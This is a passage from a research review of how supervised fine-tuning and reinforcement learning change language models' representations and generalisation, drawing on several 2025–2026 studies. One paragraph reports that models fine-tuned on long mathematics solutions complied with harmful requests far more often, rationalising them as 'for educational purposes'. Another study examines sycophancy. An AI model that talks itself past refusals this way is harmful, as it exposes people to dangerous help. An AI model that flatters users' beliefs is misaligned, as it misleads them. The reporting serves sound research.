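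On the second point, *GRRR* found no clear geometric distinction between SFT and reinforcement learning. The size of the update explains a good part of the contrast. In sequences where reinforcement learning followed SFT, its update was 0.4% to 17% of the size of the combined change, and a small update cannot rotate well-separated directions far or change singular values much, whichever method produced it. Comparing SFT and RLVR at equal update size would be fairer than comparing released models.

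The team also summarise *RL Fine-Tuning Heals the OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), in which Jin and colleagues argued that the directions of the singular vectors matter more than the singular values for out-of-distribution performance. They proposed that SFT rotates the vectors and reinforcement learning gently rotates them back. *GRRR* offers limited support for this. In 6 of 12 sequences, the rotation from reinforcement learning opposed the rotation from SFT slightly more than chance would predict. In three it pointed weakly the same way, and in the other three the result was no different from chance. Reinforcement learning therefore undoes at most a small part of the rotation from SFT.

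This evidence links rotation more strongly to the benefits of training than to its harms. *GRRR* reports only mathematics scores, and many of the models had trained on mathematics, so we can't tell from its reconstructions which part of an SFT update damages unrelated abilities.

Nearly constant singular values also do not rule out a change in the dimension of representations. Suppose the inputs to a matrix vary with variance 9 along one direction and 1 along another, and the matrix has singular values of 3 and 1. If it scales the high-variance direction by 3, the output variances are 81 and 1, and the effective rank is about 1.07. If training turns the matrix so that it scales the low-variance direction by 3 instead, both output variances are 9 and the effective rank is 2, although the singular values have not changed. A rotation in the weights could therefore raise the effective rank of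 the representations, so the turning of the weights and the expansion of the representations may be the same event. Nobody has checked this by tracing Tülu's rise back to its weight updates.

### Holding a representation still, or replacing it

The studies so far mostly observe representations or weights after training. Yang and Park, who ran the cities experiment described earlier, also intervened on representations during fine-tuning. They added a penalty to the training loss equal to the squared distance between the model's vectors at one layer and a set of target vectors for the same text. The penalty keeps the representation close to its original form if the targets come from the model's own base version, or pulls it towards a better model's representation if they come from that model.

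They tested this on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, each of which EleutherAI pretrained ten times with different random seeds. The task used invented people, cities and countries. The fine-tuning text gave the city each of the 400 people lived in and the country each city was in, but included questions about which country a person lived in for only 240 of them. The out-of-distribution test used the same question for the other 160, so the model had to combine two facts it had learned separately. Random guessing would score 0.05.

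Yang and Park fine-tuned the weakest of the ten seeds for the smaller model and two weak seeds for the larger one. They tried two teachers on the larger model, at several layers and penalty strengths. The table gives the results for deep layers.

| Fine-tuning method | Pythia-160M, layer 10 | Pythia-410M, first weak seed, layers 20 and 22 | Pythia-410M, second weak seed, layers 20 and 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
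| Ordinary | 0.222 | 0.278 | 0.370 |
| Held near its own base version | 0.256 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.31–0.37 |
| Pulled towards a better seed | 0.403 | 0.47–0.56 | 0.48–0.55 |

Holding the smaller model's representation in place helped at every layer tested, but raised accuracy to at most 0.291. Pulling it towards the representation of a teacher, a model from a better seed, helped much more. Across four fine-tuning seeds, every run with a teacher at layer 10 beat every run without one. This advantage was specific to deep layers. At layer 2, using a teacher was no better than holding the representation in place.

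Yang and Park trained a Pythia model to match the teacher's next-token predictions until the two agreed on 92 to 96% of tokens, but its test accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. In the models trained on cities, copying a representation raised accuracy for two weak seeds from below 0.10 to about 0.28, while copying behaviour left both at 0.07. The representation therefore contains something that affects later generalisation, and a model can behave like the teacher without having it.

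This is good evidence that representations play a causal role, but it has limits. Yang and Park report each model's best score during fine-tuning, chosen on the out-of-distribution test itself, which inflates the scores of all the methods. Their test also measures whether a model can combine new facts, not whether SFT damages abilities the base model already had, since the base models answered none of these questions. The chat test by Li and colleagues and the general benchmarks used by Springer and colleagues involve quite different kinds of unfamiliar data.

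The experiment also suggests that the harm from SFT depends less on how far a representation moves than on where it ends up and whether the rest of the model adapts with it. If movement were the main problem, holding the representation in place should have helped most. For the second weak seed of Pythia-410M, it was slightly worse than doing nothing, at least in the deep layers. Pulling the model towards a different seed helped most, even though this probably moves the representation much further, because the two models started from different random weights and need not use the same coordinates.

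The results are harder to use as evidence about dimension. A penalty that fixes every vector prevents the cloud of vectors from turning, spreading or shrinking, so an improvement could come from preventing any of these. Matching a teacher's vectors also copies all their properties, including dimension. To isolate the effect of dimension, a penalty would have to change the number of directions the vectors vary in while preserving the relationships between inputs that the task needs, or change those relationships while keeping the number of directions fixed.

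Yang and Park checked whether dimension could predict which pretrained models would generalise. Among their 278 models trained on cities, the effective rank, the participation ratio and similar summaries of the pretrained representations had correlations of at most 0.16, in either direction, with accuracy on the mixed questions, so each accounted for less than 3% of the variation. A linear probe for the answer, applied to the representation before fine-tuning, was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.32, or 0.64 when they restricted how much the representation could change during fine-tuning.

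The effective rank in that comparison is the base model's, as it was in the OLMo-2-1B series. In the city models, it barely predicted how well fine-tuning would generalise. But these models had all received the same amount of pretraining, so the result does not rule out an effect from the larger changes in rank over a long pretraining run, or from the dimensions that SFT itself adds.

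## Is the loss due to fine-tuning itself or to its data?

Fragile base models and rotated directions may explain how SFT does damage, but not why some SFT runs generalise well and others badly. Some researchers blame the objective, because they think a model trained to copy given answers memorises them, while a model rewarded for its own correct answers learns something more general. Others blame the answers that developers choose to train on. Li and colleagues attribute both the added dimensions and the weaker generalisation to SFT itself. Their explanation would be incomplete if two datasets gave very different results on unfamiliar tasks under the same objective.

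### How far the objectives differ

The two objectives are closer than they look. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction

average of r(y) × ∇ ln P_θ(y | x), over answers y that the model itself writes

where r(y) is the reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, only the correct answers contribute. For any one prompt, the result is the direction that SFT would take if its dataset consisted of the model's own correct answers.

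In practice, reinforcement learning keeps drawing new answers from the model as it changes, while an SFT dataset is usually fixed and comes from people or another model. Most reinforcement learning algorithms also train the model to give wrong answers less often. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common choice for RLVR, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. An ordinary comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning therefore changes both the source of the answers and the objective.

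### Evidence that SFT generalises worse

The best-known claim comes from Tianzhe Chu and colleagues in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). They trained models with SFT or reinforcement learning, then changed the task's rules or appearance. In the image version of one task, an arithmetic card game called GeneralPoints, more reinforcement learning improved both the model's visual recognition and its overall success rate, while more SFT worsened both. In the text version, reinforcement learning still needed SFT first. When the team applied reinforcement learning directly to a Llama 3.2 base model, no run improved, because the model followed instructions too poorly to earn useful rewards.

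The advantage does not appear in every model that handles images. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that neither method clearly transferred better to other kinds of task. On text-only tests, reinforcement learning without prior SFT did slightly worse than SFT.

Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) examined the same question in language models by training them on mathematics with either SFT or reinforcement learning, then testing them on other tasks. SFT improved performance on those tasks less. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) breaks such results down by skill. After training on mathematics alone, the SFT model fell below its starting level on some skills, while the reinforcement learning model had a more even profile. The latter's gains outside mathematics were small, though, so reinforcement learning may preserve other skills more than it improves them.

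Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, made the comparison tighter by training both versions from the same base model on the same mathematical dataset. They then tested them on general questions:

| Test | Qwen3-4B: base | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B: base | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
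| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| HeadQA | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
| SciQ | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

SFT lowered nine of the ten scores, and reinforcement learning raised nine. The largest changes were on CommonsenseQA and call for some caution. The smaller base model scored no better than guessing among the five options, although it answered most of the SciQ questions correctly. The test therefore probably failed to measure the model's knowledge, and the larger model's drop from 77.6 to 30.1 after SFT may have a similar cause. Without CommonsenseQA, the larger model averages 47.7 before training, 43.5 after SFT and 50.5 after reinforcement learning, so the ranking does not change.

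The SFT models copied a teacher's complete reasoning, while the others wrote their own and received feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Their training data therefore differed too, so Shi and colleagues go too far in attributing the difference in results solely to the training method.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found a similar contrast in a quite different skill, models' ability to predict their own behaviour. They asked models, for instance, whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer, or how often their code would contain a certain feature. They established the correct predictions by running each model several times and observing what it did. They scored each model by how far it beat a simple rule that ignores the individual example, because a model whose answers almost never change could otherwise score well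 by always predicting "no change".

Reinforcement learning on one type of question often helped on other types, though unevenly. SFT on the same data "collapses" on question types it wasn't trained on, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards did not repair this. The answers here come from the model's own behaviour, so SFT's failure is less likely than in the mathematics studies to come from training on an unfamiliar teacher's knowledge. This is some of the better evidence that the SFT objective is at fault, although self-prediction is an unusual task.

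A theoretical result in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) may explain the contrast. In its simplified setting, reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training tasks, while SFT strengthens only those that its demonstrations support. A new task may need a strategy that the demonstrations leave out.

But under this theorem, the outcome also depends on who wrote the demonstrations. In the accompanying experiments, Qwen3-32B wrote them, and SFT on them caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, which is more closely related to Qwen3-32B. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the fine-tuned Qwen model even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning. The two models also differed in their starting points, since the Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned and so had more assistant behaviour to lose.

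### The same questions with different answers

A cleaner test uses SFT throughout and varies only the data or the length of training. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) began by repeating the short training that Huan and colleagues had used. Qwen3-14B-Base was trained for one epoch on 20,480 mathematics problems, each with a long worked solution from Qwen3-32B. As expected, the model improved a lot at mathematics, while its other abilities improved little or got worse.

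They then trained for eight epochs. Scores on code, science and instruction following fell early, recovered, and ended above the base model's. Several other models showed the same dip and recovery. Anyone who tested only an early checkpoint would have concluded that SFT damages these abilities. Heavy training did cause broad damage, but mainly when the team ran 16 epochs at twice the usual learning rate and never lowered it.

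To see how much the answers matter, Ren and colleagues compared four datasets of about 20,000 examples each. Three use the same mathematics questions. The first has the full solutions, including long stretches of trial and error. The second keeps only the tidy summary at the end of each solution. The third has short human solutions of mixed quality, some with missing steps. The fourth replaces the mathematics problems with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base:

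| Training data | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Full solutions | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Summaries only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Human solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

With the same base model, objective and questions, the code score was 55.1% or 20.4% depending on the answers used for training. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT inherently harms generalisation, but it does not establish that answer quality caused the difference. Unlike the summaries, the human solutions did not come from a model in the same family as the student, so they may have done damage because their style was unfamiliar. There is some evidence against this explanation, since solutions from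 DeepSeek-R1, a model from another developer, worked about as well as those from Qwen3-32B.

The Countdown result also suggests that training data may not need to cover many subjects. The game involves only basic arithmetic, but training on long solutions to it improved the model's scores in science and code. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned general habits, such as checking its work and going back when an approach fails. A model seems to need enough ability to use these habits. When trained on the full mathematics solutions, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved broadly, while the 1.7-billion-parameter version improved little or got worse on every test, and its answers stayed long.

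Good data did not prevent every kind of loss. After training on the full solutions, all three models tested for safety complied with harmful requests much more often. The increase was much smaller after training on the summaries. The models' responses often included reasoning that justified complying, for example that a request was "for educational purposes". Rule-based checks found such reasoning in 67.3% of responses after training on the full solutions, 31.0% after training on the summaries, and 6.3% before either kind of training. The habit of working around obstacles may have carried over from mathematics to refusals. If so, this failure on unfamiliar inputs comes from learning something general, not from memorising individual examples.

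Ren and colleagues also trained the same base model with GRPO, using the same questions and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, inside and outside mathematics, though the two methods used different amounts of computation. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that poor generalisation from SFT may be due to bad training conditions rather than an inherent limit.

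### Giving SFT as many answers as reinforcement learning

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that most comparisons give SFT much less data than reinforcement learning, which typically draws several answers to each problem while SFT sees one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using eight answers per problem. They also trained copies of the base model by SFT, on answers from either the larger Qwen3-14B or the GRPO-trained model. The table gives average scores on 12 tests of general reasoning, on which the base model averaged 33.8 and the GRPO-trained model 43.8.

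| Source of the SFT answers | One correct answer per problem | As many answers as reinforcement learning used |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The model trained by reinforcement learning | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% from that model, 10% from Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

SFT matched reinforcement learning when it used about 138,000 answers from the right source. Hou and colleagues say the best mixture did even better, but the gap of 0.6 is about the size of the uncertainty from the test questions alone, and they trained each model only once. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture and reinforcement learning were again almost equal, at 42.6 and 42.5.

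The source of the answers matters at least as much as their number. Even with 138,000 answers, SFT on Qwen3-14B's output stayed about seven points behind. The experiment shows that the SFT objective can produce good generalisation when the answers contain what is needed. But the SFT data that worked came mostly from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so a developer may not have been able to skip that step.

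About 71% of the answers in the large datasets were wrong. GRPO makes such answers less likely, but SFT trains the model to imitate them. Two other models rated the intermediate reasoning in samples of these answers as correct or mostly correct in 82% and 91% of cases, so the wrong answers may still teach useful steps. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong answers with new correct ones left the average almost unchanged, at 43.4.

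Part of the original gap may have little to do with reasoning. MMLU-Pro, one of the 12 tests, has ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10%. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem, the model scored 1.1% on it and 0.8% on a variant, MMLU-Pro+. Scores so far below chance suggest that the model was failing to give its answers in a form that could be scored, which is a real fault in an assistant but a much narrower one than losing the ability to reason. Without these two tests, the averages are 41.7 for SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers, 43.2 for SFT on the other model's answers, and 44.7 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's lead over the weaker SFT model shrinks from 8.8 points to 3.0.

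To check whether the larger datasets helped only because they involved more computation, Hou and colleagues kept computation roughly fixed and repeated a smaller set of answers several times. General reasoning got worse. Ren and colleagues instead found that repetition helped. For the same number of updates, eight passes over about 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. The two results may be compatible, because Hou and colleagues showed the model almost seven times as many examples, counting repeats. With a small training budget, a model may need to repeat examples to learn enough from them, while with a large one it may run short of variety. Ren and colleagues also found that more distinct examples helped when the numbers of epochs and updates were equal.

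### Why coverage might matter

Hou and colleagues think that larger datasets help by including rare ways of solving problems. They had a language model label the methods in each answer, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction, and found 138 methods, a few very common and most rare. One answer per problem from the model trained by reinforcement learning covered 101 methods, and eight per problem covered 132. The answers drawn during reinforcement learning itself covered 137.

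They then built an SFT dataset without the rare methods. The model trained on it used those methods somewhat less often on MMLU-Pro than a model trained on the full range (455 times against 550), and far fewer of the answers that used them were correct (40 against 108). This is good evidence that coverage in training affects which methods a model uses later. It is weaker evidence that the methods improve general reasoning, because the team measured this on MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, the two tests where the answer format seems to have caused problems.

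They also prove a theorem about a one-layer model. Each question has K correct answers, and each answer depends on its own cue in the prompt. During training, all the cues are present and any of the K answers counts as correct. Each unfamiliar test prompt contains only one cue, so only the matching answer is correct. For each question, the SFT data contains one common answer and many rare ones.

Both methods do well on the training questions, where the chance of a wrong answer is at most ln K / K, or about 5% when K is 100. SFT can reach this level by learning the common answer and neglecting the others. After SFT, the model's attention to a cue depends on how often the matching answer appeared in the training data. Reinforcement learning rewards all correct answers alike, so the model learns to attend to every cue equally and succeeds on unfamiliar prompts whichever cue they contain.

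The theorem guarantees that SFT will do equally well on an answer that makes up at least 1/ln K of the examples for its question. If an answer makes up no more than 1/K of those examples, the model gives it a probability of at most one half. When K is 100, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%.

This condition is stricter than the paper's summary suggests. The shares for one question add up to 100%, so in any dataset at most four of the 100 answers can reach the 22% threshold. Drawing more answers from the same source makes a rare method appear more times but doesn't, on average, raise its share. The theorem depends on the share, but in the experiments a method counted as covered once it appeared 100 times.

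The theorem also favours reinforcement learning by assuming that the model starts with no preference among the cues. A real model starts with strong preferences, and reinforcement learning can strengthen them. In Tülu, long RLVR reduced the number of competition problems that the model could solve when given many attempts. The theorem clearly illustrates how SFT can fail by neglecting rare methods, but it does not explain why larger datasets closed the gap in the experiments.

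### What changes inside the models

Shi and colleagues looked in the models' representations for the source of the difference. They used a sparse crosscoder, a separate network that learns a shared dictionary of features for two models. For each token, it reconstructs both models' vectors from a few active features. Each feature has one output vector per model. The models share a feature if its two vectors are equally long, and a feature is almost unique to the fine-tuned model if its base-model vector is close to zero.

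The base model and the trained model shared most features after either kind of training. But SFT added many features that were nearly unique to the fine-tuned model and removed a fair number of the base model's, while reinforcement learning added and removed far fewer. The 50 features most distinctive of SFT were largely in place by the early checkpoints, while the 50 most distinctive of reinforcement learning kept changing until near the end of training.

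To find features that help a model generalise, the team then took the questions that the base model got wrong and the model trained by reinforcement learning got right, and looked for features that were more active in the second model. In Qwen3-4B, 50 features met this criterion on all five tests, and in Qwen2.5-7B, 16 did. Switching off these features made the models trained by reinforcement learning fail on 14% to 46% of the questions. Strengthening them in the base models led to correct answers on 12.5% to 56% of the questions.

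The way the team chose the questions weakens the evidence from these interventions. The first model started with every answer right and the base model with every answer wrong, so any disturbance that changed their scores had to lower the first and raise the second. Random guessing among four options would correct a quarter of the base model's answers on average. Intervening on the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect is specific to the features the team selected. However, the effects went in the same directions on two tests that the team had not used to select them, which makes it more likely that these features have some general role.

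*Rewriting or Reweighting?* tracks how a model represents a single behaviour instead of a whole dictionary. It studies two behaviours, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and getting stuck in repetition. For each one, the researchers selected the few dozen internal units that best predict it and found the subspace defined by the main directions in which their activity varies. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of the behaviour and measured how much the new subspace overlapped with the old one. Overlap is the average squared cosine of the angles between the old and new directions, which is 1 if the subspace has not moved and 0 if it is perpendicular to the original.

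The average overlap was 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO. Applying DPO after SFT did not restore the subspace. The researchers describe this as a contrast between SFT and reward optimisation, but DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, so these runs do not test reinforcement learning on a model's own answers.

The average angle after SFT was about 25°. If every direction had turned by that amount, the overlap would have been 0.82, so some must have turned much further than others. Like the angles Rofin and colleagues measured, these figures do not show whether SFT turned the old directions or replaced some of them.

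Both studies suggest that SFT reorganises representations more than the alternatives do, but neither separates the effect of the objective from that of the source of the answers. Applying the same crosscoder to the models that Hou and colleagues trained on answers from different sources would help separate the two. If SFT on answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning still produced many new features, the reorganisation would come from the objective and would not necessarily harm generalisation. If it produced few, the teacher's answers would be the more likely cause.

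### What broad data would have to do to effective rank

These studies do not provide the measurement that Li and colleagues need for their argument. Hou and colleagues count methods, and Shi and colleagues count features. Counting features does not give the number of dimensions, because a dictionary can contain many more features than the vectors have coordinates, and a new feature can lie along directions the base model already used.

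The closest evidence comes from *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, which reports how many principal directions account for 90% of the variance in the units selected for each behaviour in 23 public models. These models include ten pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The tuned version needed fewer directions in seven pairs and more in three for sycophancy, and fewer in six and more in four for repetition. For sycophancy, the number rose from 8 to 20 in Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 12 to 6 in Mistral-Nemo. Instruction-tuned models therefore did not consistently need more directions than their base models. However, these figures describe a few dozen units rather than whole representations, and the number of selected units also varied. Many instruction-tuned models have also had training beyond SFT.

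If added dimensions cause the loss of generalisation, then among datasets that a model fits equally well, those that lead to better generalisation should raise effective rank less on the same measurement texts. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the human solutions should have raised it more than the full solutions did. The rank should also have risen while scores outside mathematics fell, then dropped as those scores recovered. A steady rise in rank like Tülu's while scores recovered would mean that added dimensions are not enough to harm generalisation.

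If the coverage argument is right, broad data could do the opposite. Suppose a model represents each solution method along its own direction, with variance in proportion to how often the method appears. If four methods have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, those directions have an effective rank of 2.56. If a broader dataset makes the shares equal, the effective rank rises to 4. The model would gain dimensions by learning the methods that help it on new tasks.

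Li and colleagues could still be right if broad data removes more directions that encode quirks than it adds directions that encode methods. If variance is spread equally across directions, a narrow dataset that produces two directions for methods and six for quirks gives an effective rank of 8, while a broad one that produces four and two gives a rank of 6. But if the broad dataset left five directions for quirks, the rank would be 9. The model would then have a higher effective rank than under the narrow dataset, with more useful directions and fewer harmful ones.

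It would be particularly useful to compare effective rank in the two models from Hou and colleagues that scored 43.8 and 43.7. Both started from the same base model, but one was trained with reinforcement learning and the other with SFT, mostly on the kind of answers that the first had learned to write. In Tülu, effective rank rose during SFT and fell during RLVR. If it also rose in one of these models and fell in the other, then similarly good generalisation can accompany either change. If it fell in both, the source of the answers would explain the rise in Tülu better than the SFT objective would.
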